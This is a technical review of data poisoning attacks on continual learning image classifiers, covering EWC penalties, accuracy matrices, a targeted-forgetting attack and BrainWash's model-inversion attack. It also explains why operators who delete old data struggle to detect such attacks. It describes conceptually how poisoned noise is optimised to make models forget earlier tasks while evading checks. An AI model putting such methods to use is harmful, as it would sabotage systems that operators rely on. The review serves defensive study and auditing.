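# Poisoning attacks on continual learning systems and the difficulty of auditing models that discard old data

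## Continual learning, data poisoning and the checks that need old data

In continual learning, one model is trained on a sequence of tasks, usually with access only to the current task's data. Each task is a batch of training data with its own classes or kind of input, such as cats and dogs first, then lorries and ships a month later. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Someone who tampers with a new task's data can damage what the model learned from earlier tasks, and the operator (whoever trains and runs the model) has often discarded the examples that would have revealed the damage. Most of the research uses small image classifiers, networks that sort pictures of digits or everyday objects into ten or a hundred classes. It is mostly unknown how far the results apply to larger systems.

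### Why networks forget and why operators delete

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the training data. When it is then trained on a second task, nothing in the ordinary procedure keeps the weights at values that suited the first. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Researchers expected some loss, but according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. Experiments on simple networks in 1989 and 1990 showed instead that even a little training on new data drastically damaged what the networks had learned before. This happens even when the network has enough capacity for both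 tasks, since the same network can learn both when their data are mixed together.

The obvious cure for forgetting is joint training, which means training on the data of all tasks at once. When van de Ven and colleagues wrote, this was mostly what industry did, periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data. The drawback is the compute required, which Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, put at more than 10,000 GPU-days for the large models of the time. Continual learning is an attempt to get most of the benefit with much less compute. It involves a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn new knowledge. For example, freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the model from learning.

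The difficulty of continual learning depends on what the model has to work out for itself. Suppose the tasks are pairs of handwritten digits, 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. In task-incremental learning, the model knows which pair an image comes from and chooses between two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it answers one fixed question, such as whether the digit is odd or even, without knowing the pair. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all ten digits. Methods that do well in the first two settings often struggle in the third, so accuracy in one setting is a poor predictor of accuracy in another.

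Verwimp and colleagues looked at 77 continual learning papers from four large conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited how many old examples a method may store, and most stored no raw examples at all. The literature gives several reasons for discarding old data. Storage costs money, and a model that keeps learning on a small device, such as a domestic robot, may have no room for its past inputs and no connection to a server that does. Privacy is another reason. Verwimp and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that had sent images from inside people's homes, some of them sensitive, back to the manufacturer for labelling. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased, and company policies may close access to data after a few months.

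Saving disk space is a weak reason to delete old data in a data centre. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that storing all of CLEAR, a large image benchmark for continual learning, costs a few cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, also name GPU time as the main bottleneck in modern systems and argue for methods that assume plentiful memory. An operator who deletes old examples only to save disk space loses the ability to test old tasks and saves almost no money.

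Prabhu and colleagues also doubt the privacy argument for discarding old data. They object that a learning algorithm should not choose which personal records to keep, as many replay methods in effect do. They add that deleting records does not remove the information, because trained networks retain traces of their training examples, and other researchers have reconstructed many such examples from a trained model alone. Both points seem right, but a hospital or phone maker with a duty to delete records must still do so, even if the model retains traces of them. It then has to run a model whose earlier abilities it can no longer measure directly.

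### Three ways to protect old tasks

Methods against forgetting fall into three main families, the division that *SPARS* (2026), a paper on selecting which regions of a network to update, also uses alongside a class of hybrids. (Van de Ven and colleagues cut more finely and arrive at six.)

Regularisation-based methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and store no old data. A closely related method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's outputs on the new inputs, measured against a copy of the earlier model.

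Replay mixes old training examples, or imitations of them, into later training. The usual form keeps a small store of old examples, called a replay buffer. Generative replay instead trains a second model to produce artificial examples that resemble the old data. This second model is hard to train well when the data are complex, and harder still when it also has to learn task by task.

The third family gives each task separate parameters. In the extreme case, each task has its own network, which prevents forgetting because later training never changes the earlier networks. However, the system grows with every task, shares little knowledge between tasks, and requires each input's task to be identified.

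Each family leaves an auditor something different to check. A buffer keeps a few real examples, but the model has trained on them repeatedly, so testing on them overstates its performance. Methods with separate parameters keep the old weights, which the operator can compare bit for bit with a saved copy. Regularisation keeps a saved copy of the old weights and their importance scores, but no examples. It leaves the least to test on, and much of the research on poisoning targets it.

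### What the elastic weight consolidation penalty measures

The standard regularisation-based method is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. While the model learns a new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and θ_i for one of them. L_new is the ordinary loss, the model's error on the new task's data. θ*_i is weight i's value when training on the old task ended, so (θ_i − θ*_i)² is the squared distance the weight has since moved. F_i is the estimated importance of that weight for the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on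 the weights that matter more. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, so the model forgets as it would in ordinary training, while a very large λ keeps the weights from moving, so the model doesn't learn the new task.

The importance F_i comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, writes its exact form for a classifier as

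F_i = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to label y for input x. The formula needs old inputs, so the operator has to evaluate it at the end of the old task, while the data still exist. After that the data can go. Two numbers per weight, θ*_i and F_i, stand in for the entire old dataset.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) usefully reduces forgetting. Van de Ven split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each and told the model which task each image came from. Final accuracy averaged 69.5% across the tasks with no protection against forgetting and 84.9% with EWC.

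Once the old data are gone, EWC computes its penalty only from weights and stored constants, without checking the model's answers on old inputs. A small penalty means that the weights EWC scores as important have stayed near their old values. Concluding from this that the model still performs the old task requires correct importance scores, weights that matter independently of one another (EWC ignores interactions between them), and changes small enough for a quadratic approximation to hold.

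A made-up case shows how much the penalty depends on the importance scores. With λ at 100, a weight with importance 2 moves by 0.1 and adds 50 × 2 × 0.01 = 1 to the penalty. Another weight with importance 0.0001 moves by 3, thirty times as far, and adds only 0.045. The second move is harmless if 0.0001 is accurate, but if that estimate is too low, the model may have lost a good deal of its old ability with almost no increase in the penalty.

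There is good evidence that the estimates are too low. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested theirs by training an agent on a single Atari game and adding random noise to its weights, only in directions that had no effect on the output according to the Fisher information. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it did under noise shaped to imitate the changes that EWC permits. They concluded that the method is over-confident about which parameters are unimportant.

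Later work found a specific cause. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that for weights in the final layer, the usual importance score contains the factor (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the factor for that class is 0.16. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller. The examples that the model has learned best therefore add almost nothing to the protection of the weights that encode them, and most examples may be of this kind because operators compute the scores after training. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the same weakness to the size of the loss gradient in general, not only in classification. A well-fitted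 example has a small loss and a small gradient now, but later training can still destroy the fit.

Both papers propose repairs to the penalty, but the gains vary a lot. Wiest's repair beat EWC by 2 percentage points in a held-out test on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of familiar objects. Liu and Chang's raised final accuracy by more than 53 points in their most favourable setting, where ordinary EWC had nearly collapsed. Better scores mean less forgetting, but the repaired penalty still doesn't measure forgetting, because it is still a weighted sum of distances.

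An operator also cannot pick one value of the penalty as an alarm level and reuse it elsewhere, because the same value can mean quite different things in two codebases. Van de Ven found at least five ways of computing F_i in use, and the best setting of λ differed by orders of magnitude between them. Two popular software libraries use a shortcut, probably the most common of the five, that sums the gradients of many examples before squaring.

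### The accuracy matrix and backward transfer

The direct way to find out whether a model still performs its old tasks is to test it on them. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes the method of recording these tests that most of the field now uses. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task and enters the results in an accuracy matrix, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The invented example below has three tasks and omits tests on tasks the model has not yet learned.

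| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Backward transfer condenses the matrix into one number, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the time when the model learned each of them and now. For T tasks,

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i=1}^{T−1} (R(T,i) − R(i,i))

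A negative value means forgetting. In the example, task 1 fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and task 2 from 0.94 to 0.92, so BWT = ½ × (−0.35 − 0.02) = −0.185. The sum excludes task 3 because it is the latest. The first column also shows when the damage occurred, since task 1 was fine after the second update and broken after the third.

These measurements require a test set for every task, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato explicitly assume. An operator who deletes each task's data, including the test examples, can fill in only the diagonal of the matrix. In the example, that operator sees 0.95, then 0.94, then 0.95, which looks like a healthy system. The 0.60 is still true of the model, but the operator has no data left to measure it. Backward transfer can't be computed either, because every term in the sum needs a fresh test on an old task.

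Liu and Chang's experiments include a real case with no attacker and a model somewhat larger than the usual test networks. They trained a model that takes both images and text on four tasks in sequence. Three involved answering questions or reasoning about pictures, and one tested whether a picture supports a sentence. Under ordinary EWC, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 67.9% to 18.7% by the end of training, the second from 72.9% to 52.1%, and the third from 74.6% to 41.8%. That gives a backward transfer of about −34 percentage points, compared with about −21 under the repaired version. Accuracy on the newest task was 59.3% under ordinary EWC and 59.4% under the repaired version. An operator with only the newest test set could not have told the two models apart, even though the one trained with ordinary EWC had lost far more accuracy on the earlier tasks.

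The same figures show that a model can lose 34 points through ordinary forgetting, so poor backward transfer does not prove poisoning. Before suspecting an attack, the operator needs to know roughly how much forgetting is normal for that method and kind of task.

The average has two further weaknesses. First, it dilutes damage to a single task. With twenty tasks, a fall of 0.35 on one and no change on the rest gives a backward transfer of about −0.018, too small to prompt an investigation. Second, a model can have good backward transfer and still perform poorly. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, with twenty tasks of rotated handwritten digits, training a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56. EWC scored −0.19 and 0.55. Their own method, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them,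 scored +0.05 and 0.86. The columns of the matrix are therefore more useful for an audit than the average.

### What a poisoner may want

The poisoner's aim affects how much of the damage a full accuracy matrix would show. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual division into indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors.

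An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model worse in general. In a continual learner, it may harm performance on earlier tasks, the current task, or tasks the model has not yet learned. If the operator can test all of these tasks, the harm shows up in many test results at once.

A targeted attack aims at particular inputs or situations and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. In continual learning, an attacker can also target one earlier task, an option that static training does not offer. Such an attack shows up only in that task's column of the matrix. If the target is smaller, such as a few particular images, even that column may hardly change.

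A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. Ordinary test images don't contain the square, so the model may pass every test in the matrix even though anyone who knows the pattern can set off the planted behaviour.

Attacks with the same aim can differ in what the attacker changes. Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs and leaves their labels correct, so a reviewer who checks whether each picture of a ship carries the label "ship" will find nothing wrong.

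### Static and continual pipelines, check by check

In a static pipeline, the operator keeps all the data and retrains on it jointly. This pipeline can still be poisoned, but the operator can run four checks that become fully or partly impossible in a continual pipeline once the old data are gone.

| Check | Static pipeline | Continual pipeline after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Test on everything learned | Available | Current task only |
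| Search the data after a fault appears | Available | Current task only |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Available, at high cost | Return to saved weights |
| Compare new data with old | Available | Stored summaries only |

The most serious loss is testing. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) state in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that without the old data, operators can judge the model only by its training accuracy on the current task. Most operators also hold back part of each new task for validation, but as Pawlak and colleagues point out, that part comes from the same delivery as the rest. If the supplier poisoned the delivery, the validation examples are poisoned too, and the model does well on them. Operators could restore this check with retained test sets, which are labelled examples of each earlier task kept only for testing, where the law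 and the device allow them.

Suppose users report that a model has stopped recognising ships. In a static pipeline, an engineer can investigate by pulling up the ship images, looking at training examples that resemble the failing ones, and sorting them by supplier and date. In a continual pipeline, the ship images were deleted long ago, and they were probably not poisoned. If a later task did the damage, the poison is in images of something else, which the engineer has no reason to suspect from the complaint and which may also have been deleted. If somebody kept a log of who supplied each task and when, the engineer can still use it to narrow suspicion to a supplier, but it will not show what the supplier did.

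Retraining without the suspect data fully removes their influence, because the new model never sees them, but Verwimp and colleagues note that this takes a great deal of computation and access to all the previous training data. In continual learning, the operator can instead roll back to the weights saved before the model learned a suspect task. Rollback needs a saved copy of the model for each task but no old examples, so it still works after the old data have been deleted. How much learning is lost depends on how soon the operator acts. Rolling back straight after a bad fourth task loses only that task. If the fault comes to light after the seventh, rolling back also loses the fifth, sixth and seventh, and the model can't relearn them because their data are gone.

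Besides allowing these checks, a static pipeline also includes clean examples of the other classes throughout training. Pawlak and colleagues found that these examples largely confined the harm to the poisoned classes, whereas in a continual learner the harm could spread to other tasks.

Comparing new data with old is a weaker check than it sounds, even when the old data still exist. Filters for poisoned data mostly look for outliers and, as Pawlak and colleagues observe, assume that only a small fraction of the data is bad. That is reasonable for a large joint dataset with many suppliers, but a single task may come from one supplier, who can alter all of it and leave no clean majority for the bad examples to stand out from. Old data would provide an outside reference, but a new task is expected to differ from old ones, so a difference is little evidence of poisoning. Some continual methods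 store the mean and variance of each old class, which allows a rough comparison after the examples are deleted. The operator can inspect the new data only until they are deleted too, which in a pipeline that clears each task before the next arrives limits inspection to the length of one task.

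## An attack on one earlier task that training accuracy does not show

Han and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean research university, designed an attack that poisons a new task's images to make the model forget one earlier task of the attacker's choosing. Accuracy on the new task stays close to normal, so the attack passes what they consider the only check left once the old data are gone. They posted the work in 2022 and presented it in 2023 at ICIP, an image processing conference.

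An older attack, described in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020), also targeted one earlier task. It put a small grey square on 1% of the training images in later tasks and gave those images a false label. An EWC model then mislabelled most first-task images that carried the square but still classified 98% of ordinary ones correctly. The attack by Han and colleagues needs no square and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Any fair test of the old task would therefore reveal it, but the operator may be unable to run one.

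### What the attacker optimises

The attacker trains a second network that takes a clean image from the new task and produces noise to add to it. The noise can change each pixel by at most 0.2, a fifth of the way from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The labels stay correct, so this is clean-label poisoning.

The attacker chooses the noise so that, after learning from the noisy images, the victim model has high error on the target task but unchanged outputs on the other old tasks. To measure both effects, the attacker simulates the update on a copy of the victim, using the same method the operator uses to limit forgetting, and tests the copy on the old data.

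The attacker also wants the victim to learn the new task properly, but the objective has no term for that. The victim still learns the task through the operator's ordinary training, because the labels are correct and the noise is limited.

An attacker has to make a deliberate effort to keep the other old tasks intact. Han and colleagues ran the attack on task 1 with and without the part of the objective that protects those tasks, and measured backward transfer on tasks 2, 3 and 4. Under EWC it was −0.0129 with no attack, −0.0717 with the attack that lacked this part and −0.0195 with the full attack. Compared with no attack, the attack without this part lowered backward transfer by about six points, and the full attack lowered it by less than one. The other method they tested gave a similar pattern, at −0.0087, −0.0600 and −0.0237.

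Targeting only task 1 doesn't hide the attack any better from an operator who can't test any old task, because that operator couldn't see damage to tasks 2, 3 and 4 either. It might hide the attack from users, who Han and colleagues say could lose trust in a model that fails on all its earlier tasks. An operator who had kept tests for some old tasks but not for the target would also see little. The comparison omits how far accuracy on task 1 fell under the cruder attack, so it doesn't show how much damage the attacker gives up for concealment.

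### The effect on permuted digits

The clearest results come from permuted MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the permuted version, the model names the digit in every task, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed random order. Han and colleagues used five such tasks and poisoned the fifth. They tested EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which also penalises changes to important weights but estimates their importance during training instead of at the end. The table gives test accuracy after all five tasks.

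| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, clean data | 0.806 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| EWC, clean data | 0.903 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| EWC, random noise | 0.866 | 0.936 | 0.927 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| EWC, attack on task 1 | 0.601 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| EWC, attack on task 2 | 0.905 | 0.563 | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| SI, clean data | 0.910 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
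| SI, random noise | 0.915 | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| SI, attack on task 1 | 0.519 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| SI, attack on task 2 | 0.858 | 0.562 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.962 |

When the attack targeted task 1, accuracy on that task fell from 0.903 to 0.601 under EWC and from 0.910 to 0.519 under SI. Both models still did better than guessing, which would score about 0.1, but they got four or five digits in ten wrong instead of one. A model with no protection against forgetting kept an accuracy of 0.806 on task 1 after training on clean data, so the poison did more than cancel the EWC penalty.

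A control with random noise tests whether any disturbance of the new images would have done the same damage. Under EWC, random noise lowered task 1 accuracy by about four points, compared with thirty for the attack, and under SI it had no effect. Most of the damage therefore comes from the design of the attacker's noise, if the random noise was equally strong, which the paper doesn't state.

Under EWC, the attack lowered accuracy on task 5 from 0.970 to 0.962, and random noise lowered it to 0.962 as well. An operator who saw 0.962 could not tell an attack from slightly noisy data, and would have no reason to suspect either without knowing that clean data would have given 0.970.

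These are test accuracies. Han and colleagues never report training accuracy, which their argument is about, but a model that classifies 96% of unseen digits correctly has very probably learned its training images about as well.

The attack was less well concealed under SI when task 2 was the target, because tasks 1, 3 and 4 also lost about five points each. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be random variation, but the drops of thirty to forty points on the target tasks are far too large to explain that way.

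### Split digits, where the targeting fails

The second benchmark, split MNIST, is the sequence of five digit pairs, with 0 and 1 first and 8 and 9 last. Without any poison, EWC scored 0.432 on task 1 and 0.125 on task 3, where random guessing would give 0.5. These scores conflict with Han and colleagues' statement that they chose their experiments so that accuracy on all past tasks would be high before the attack.

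The reason is probably the output layer. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), EWC averaged 98.6% on split MNIST in the task-incremental setting, where each pair of digits has separate outputs, and 64.0% in the domain-incremental setting, where all the pairs share two outputs. The unattacked EWC model of Han and colleagues also averages about 64%, which suggests that it uses shared outputs. A 4 and a 9 look alike but require opposite answers when outputs are shared, so learning the last pair can turn correct answers about an earlier pair into wrong ones, which would explain a score well below chance.

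Such a model had little accuracy for an attacker to destroy. Under EWC, the attack on task 1 lowered accuracy on that task from 0.432 to 0.383, and random noise alone lowered it to 0.413. Accuracy on task 2 started higher and fell from 0.742 to 0.556 when task 2 was the target, but random noise alone produced about half that drop. It fell nearly as far, to 0.584, when the target was task 1. Under SI, the attack on task 1 lowered accuracy by about nine points on that task and about thirteen on task 4, which the attacker was trying to leave unaffected. Accuracy on task 3 rose by twelve points.

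Han and colleagues attribute this to digits sharing shapes, such as 1 and 7 or 3 and 8, so that an attack on one task inevitably changes weights that other tasks use. They still conclude that the untargeted tasks stayed within a reasonable range, which is generous because one of them lost more accuracy than the target did. A much better test would have been the version with separate outputs, where EWC prevents almost all forgetting, but they did not run it.

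Shared shapes matter for how far the permuted result travels. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, call permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case scenario", because shuffling the pixels makes each task's images unrecognisable to a model that has learned the others. Real new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones. Their complaint was that the benchmark flatters methods such as EWC, but it may flatter a targeted attacker as well. Tasks with nothing in common should be easier to damage one at a time. So the good evidence for a precise attack comes from the less realistic benchmark, and on the benchmark with overlapping tasks the precision mostly disappeared. (The second result is weak evidence too, since the unattacked model was already failing.)

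### The attacker holds what the operator deleted

The attacker needs the training data for every task, old and new, and the victim model as it is before it learns the new task. The attacker's rehearsal also uses the victim's method for preventing forgetting. Han and colleagues thus assume that the attacker has all the old data even though the operator can't keep any of it.

An attacker can have old data that the operator no longer has. A single supplier might have delivered every task and kept copies, or an employee could have copied the data before deletion. But many ordinary cases don't fit this description. If the old data are public, for example, both the attacker and the operator can download them. Pawlak and colleagues compare the assumptions behind seven attacks on continual learners, including their own, and consider access to several tasks' data or to the model unrealistic. I think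 that is too strong for an insider, though it seems fair for an outside contributor who supplies one batch of images.

Attacks of this general kind can work without the old data. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) replaces the data with approximations extracted from the model, though the attacker still needs the model itself.

### Whether current-task accuracy is really the only check

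Han and colleagues attribute the lack of any check besides training accuracy to memory limits and privacy. That explanation holds only if the operator cannot keep any old data, even a small test set.

Memory limits are a poor reason to discard all the test images from an old task, because an operator with room for EWC also has room for some of those images. The network that van de Ven and Tolias used for permuted MNIST has about two million weights, and standard EWC stores two numbers per weight for each old task, or about 16 megabytes per task at four bytes a number. A hundred test images from the same task take about 0.1 megabytes.

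Privacy is a better reason, but it doesn't always rule out testing the old task. In an example from Farquhar and Gal, one hospital develops a diagnostic system on its own patients and a second hospital refines it on different patients, but the first hospital's records can't leave the building. Only the first hospital can test the old task, and only if it receives the updated model. Nobody can run the test if the law requires everyone to erase the records, or if a device learned from private images that it never stored.

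Some current systems keep the test examples. *PAPER2LLM++* (Pu, Zhao and Yin, 2026) describes a procedure that updates language models of seven and eight billion parameters from a stream of research papers about model failures. After each accepted update, it sets aside up to 50 examples that it never trains on and runs them again to test each later candidate update. It rejects any candidate that reverses too much of the earlier improvement. The procedure is meant to catch ordinary forgetting, and nobody has tried this attack against it, but a check on old behaviour would work the same way whether or not the damage was deliberate.

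An operator who has never been able to test old tasks also has trouble choosing λ, the strength of the EWC penalty. Researchers usually try many values and test each on all the tasks, which they can do because benchmarks supply the test data. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) objects that this tuning can't be carried over to real deployments, and proposes choosing the settings on a separate dataset. The choice of λ matters a good deal, since van de Ven and Tolias needed values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones to make EWC work on split MNIST. An operator with no old data and no similar dataset to tune on may have a model that forgets badly even without an attack.

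### From the experiment to deployed systems

Han and colleagues found that small changes to one task's images can make a small digit classifier lose much of its ability on a chosen earlier task, with almost no effect on its accuracy on the new task. They also conclude that the attack "cannot be noticed until inference on the target task occurs", even in deployed models. The experiment supports this only for an operator who checks accuracy on the new task and nothing else, because no one inspected the noisy images, screened them with a filter, or compared the weight changes with those from a clean update. Noise is also easy to hide in permuted digits, which already look like static. The same amount of noise in a photograph of a ship might draw attention.

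There is also little evidence about larger models. Four years later, *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026), whose attacks also harm tasks the model has yet to learn, still used MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A large pretrained model might forget less from one update, or its tasks might overlap so much that an attacker can't damage one alone. Either would make this attack harder, but no one has measured either effect.

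In the permuted experiment, a modest number of retained task 1 images would have been enough to detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.60. An operator who tested the model on them straight after task 5 could have rolled it back at once.

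## An attacker who reconstructs the old data from the model

The attack by Han and colleagues needed the training data of every earlier task. BrainWash, which Abbasi and colleagues presented in 2024 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, works without that data. The attacker has the current model, including its weights, and the data for the next task. The attacker uses the weights to reconstruct rough substitutes for the deleted examples, then uses those substitutes to design noise that makes the model forget. The attack targets all the earlier tasks together instead of one chosen task.

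The attacker also doesn't need to know how the operator protects old tasks. Access to the weights is still a strong assumption. An outsider who only supplies images would not have them, unless the operator publishes the model or ships it on devices that a customer can open up. (The victim in the paper's example is a home robot that learns one room after another.)

### Reconstructing examples from the weights

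Model inversion recovers approximate training data from a trained model. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights, inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. The attacker starts from random pixels, picks a class such as "ship", and changes the pixels a little at a time to raise the probability that the model assigns to "ship". After many steps, the model confidently classifies the image as a ship. Repeating this for every class of every old task produces a labelled dataset that the attacker can use in place of the deleted one.

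Very different images can lead a network to the same answer, and many that it labels "ship" look nothing like a ship. Abbasi and colleagues therefore add constraints to the reconstruction. Some favour smooth images with moderate pixel values, as in natural photographs. Another requires the reconstructed images to produce means and variances similar to those stored in the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers, which are common in image networks, record the running mean and variance of the signals passing through them during training. The stored values crudely summarise the training data, and they stay in the model after the operator deletes the images.

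Abbasi and colleagues ran the attack with real and with reconstructed old data to measure how much weaker it is with reconstructions. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each, and attacked a model protected by EWC. The table gives forgetting in percentage points, calculated as backward transfer with the sign reversed.

| Old data available to the attacker | Forgetting |
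|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2 |
| Reconstructed, without constraints | 23.6 |
| Reconstructed, with constraints | 28.8 |
| Real | 28.16 |

The attacker did no measurably worse without the original data, though the gap between 28.8 and 28.16 is too small to show that reconstructed data work better. Even the crude reconstructions produced about 80% of the extra forgetting. Deleting the old data barely hindered an attacker who had the weights, but it took away the operator's means of testing the model.

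### The two levels of the optimisation

The attacker has to choose the noise before the operator starts the training run that determines its effect. Abbasi and colleagues treat this as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker adds candidate noise to the new images and trains a copy of the model on them. In the outer problem, the attacker measures the copy's error on the reconstructed old images and adjusts the noise to increase that error. The adjusted noise would have produced a different copy, so the attacker repeats both steps.

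Tracing the influence of every pixel through a whole training run would give an exact solution but is impractical, so the attacker simulates only one training step each time. The attacker also trains the copy without any protection against forgetting, because they don't know which kind the operator uses. Even with these simplifications, the noise increased forgetting under all five regularisation-based methods tested. BrainWash is a clean-label attack because the labels stay correct.

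The attack has two versions. The "reckless" attacker assumes that nobody checks the model on the new task, and cares only about forgetting. The "cautious" attacker expects this check, so the outer level also includes the model's error on clean images from the new task.

### How much the model forgets

The next table gives the results for EWC on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, which has larger photographs. Both datasets are split into ten tasks of ten classes, and the attacker poisons the tenth task. The noise changes each pixel by at most 0.1 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). BWT is backward transfer in percentage points, and accuracy is the percentage of clean images from the last task that the model classifies correctly.

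| | CIFAR-100 BWT | CIFAR-100 accuracy | miniImageNet BWT | miniImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | −5.2 | 68.3 | −3.9 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | −5.1 | 67.0 | −1.5 | 64.2 |
| Cautious, 0.1 | −9.5 | 58.8 | −15.0 | 42.5 |
| Reckless, 0.1 | −12.6 | 51.0 | −23.1 | 28.3 |
| Random noise, 0.3 | −12.2 | 57.5 | −14.6 | 58.0 |
| Cautious, 0.3 | −24.7 | 42.2 | −27.9 | 32.2 |
| Reckless, 0.3 | −29.1 | 25.5 | −34.4 | 22.5 |

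With the smaller noise on CIFAR-100, random changes barely affected the old tasks, while the reckless attack more than doubled the forgetting. The effect was much larger on miniImageNet. The paper gives only one number per setting, so small differences call for caution. For example, random noise at 0.1 on miniImageNet appears to raise accuracy on the last task by seven points over clean data, but most of that is probably variation between runs.

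With the larger noise, part of the damage has little to do with the attacker's design, since random noise of that strength alone brought backward transfer on CIFAR-100 down to −12.2. The CVPR version of the paper also reports results for three older poisoning methods not designed for continual learners, which lowered backward transfer to between −19.4 and −22.9. The cautious attack caused more forgetting than any of the three and left accuracy on the new task higher, at 42.2% compared with 35.3% for the best of the others. BrainWash's main advantage over generic poison may therefore be that it causes forgetting with less harm to the new task.

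A late attack does less harm to each old task than an early one but leaves the operator with more damaged tasks to find. Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty smaller tasks and measured forgetting straight after a poisoned tenth, fifteenth or twentieth task. Average forgetting per earlier task was 17.5, 14.6 and 14.0 points, compared with about 1.4 to 2.2 without poison. They attributed the decline to the poisoned task being a smaller share of all the training. But these averages cover nine, fourteen and nineteen earlier tasks. Summed over those tasks, the attack added about 145 points of lost accuracy when it hit the tenth task and about 226 when it hit the twentieth.

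### What checking the new task achieves

Checking the new task usually forces a weaker attack. In the main results, the cautious attack caused less forgetting than the reckless one in 21 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and noise strength. With the smaller noise on CIFAR-100, the reckless attacker added 7.4 points of forgetting to the clean baseline and the cautious one added 4.3, about 40% less. With the larger noise, the difference was under 20%.

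The cautious attacker also doesn't stay completely hidden, because accuracy on the last CIFAR-100 task fell from 68.3% to 58.8%. Han and colleagues caused a far smaller drop on permuted digits, even though their attack was not explicitly designed to protect the new task. The difference may be because digits are much easier to classify than photographs.

An operator would need something to compare 58.8% with to notice a problem. The 68.3% comes from a model trained on the clean version of the task, which the operator never receives. Scores on other tasks are a rough guide at best, because some sets of classes are harder to tell apart. Scores also vary by method, and the five methods ranged from 62.6% to 81.5% on the clean version of this task. A low score does not necessarily mean the current data is poisoned. Strong random noise, such as a bad camera might produce, gave 57.5%, and Kluss and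 Bunzel found that poison in an earlier task can lower the score even when the current data is entirely clean. An operator whose validation images came from the poisoned delivery might also see a different score from those in the table, which are for clean images.

In some settings, accuracy on the new task was a poor guide to performance on the old ones. Riemannian Walk, another regularisation-based method, scored 40.6% on the last of twenty tasks from the 200-class tinyImageNet dataset when the data were clean. After the reckless attack with the smaller noise, it scored 44.2%, which the operator would have seen as a slight improvement, while backward transfer fell from −14.1 to −25.7. The opposite happened on CIFAR-100 with ANCL, a method that trains an auxiliary network to balance old and new learning. The cautious attack lowered accuracy on the new task by twenty points but backward transfer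 by less than one point.

A surprisingly low score is therefore a good reason to test the old tasks, but a normal score is weak evidence that the model still performs them as well as before.

### Stronger penalties and replay

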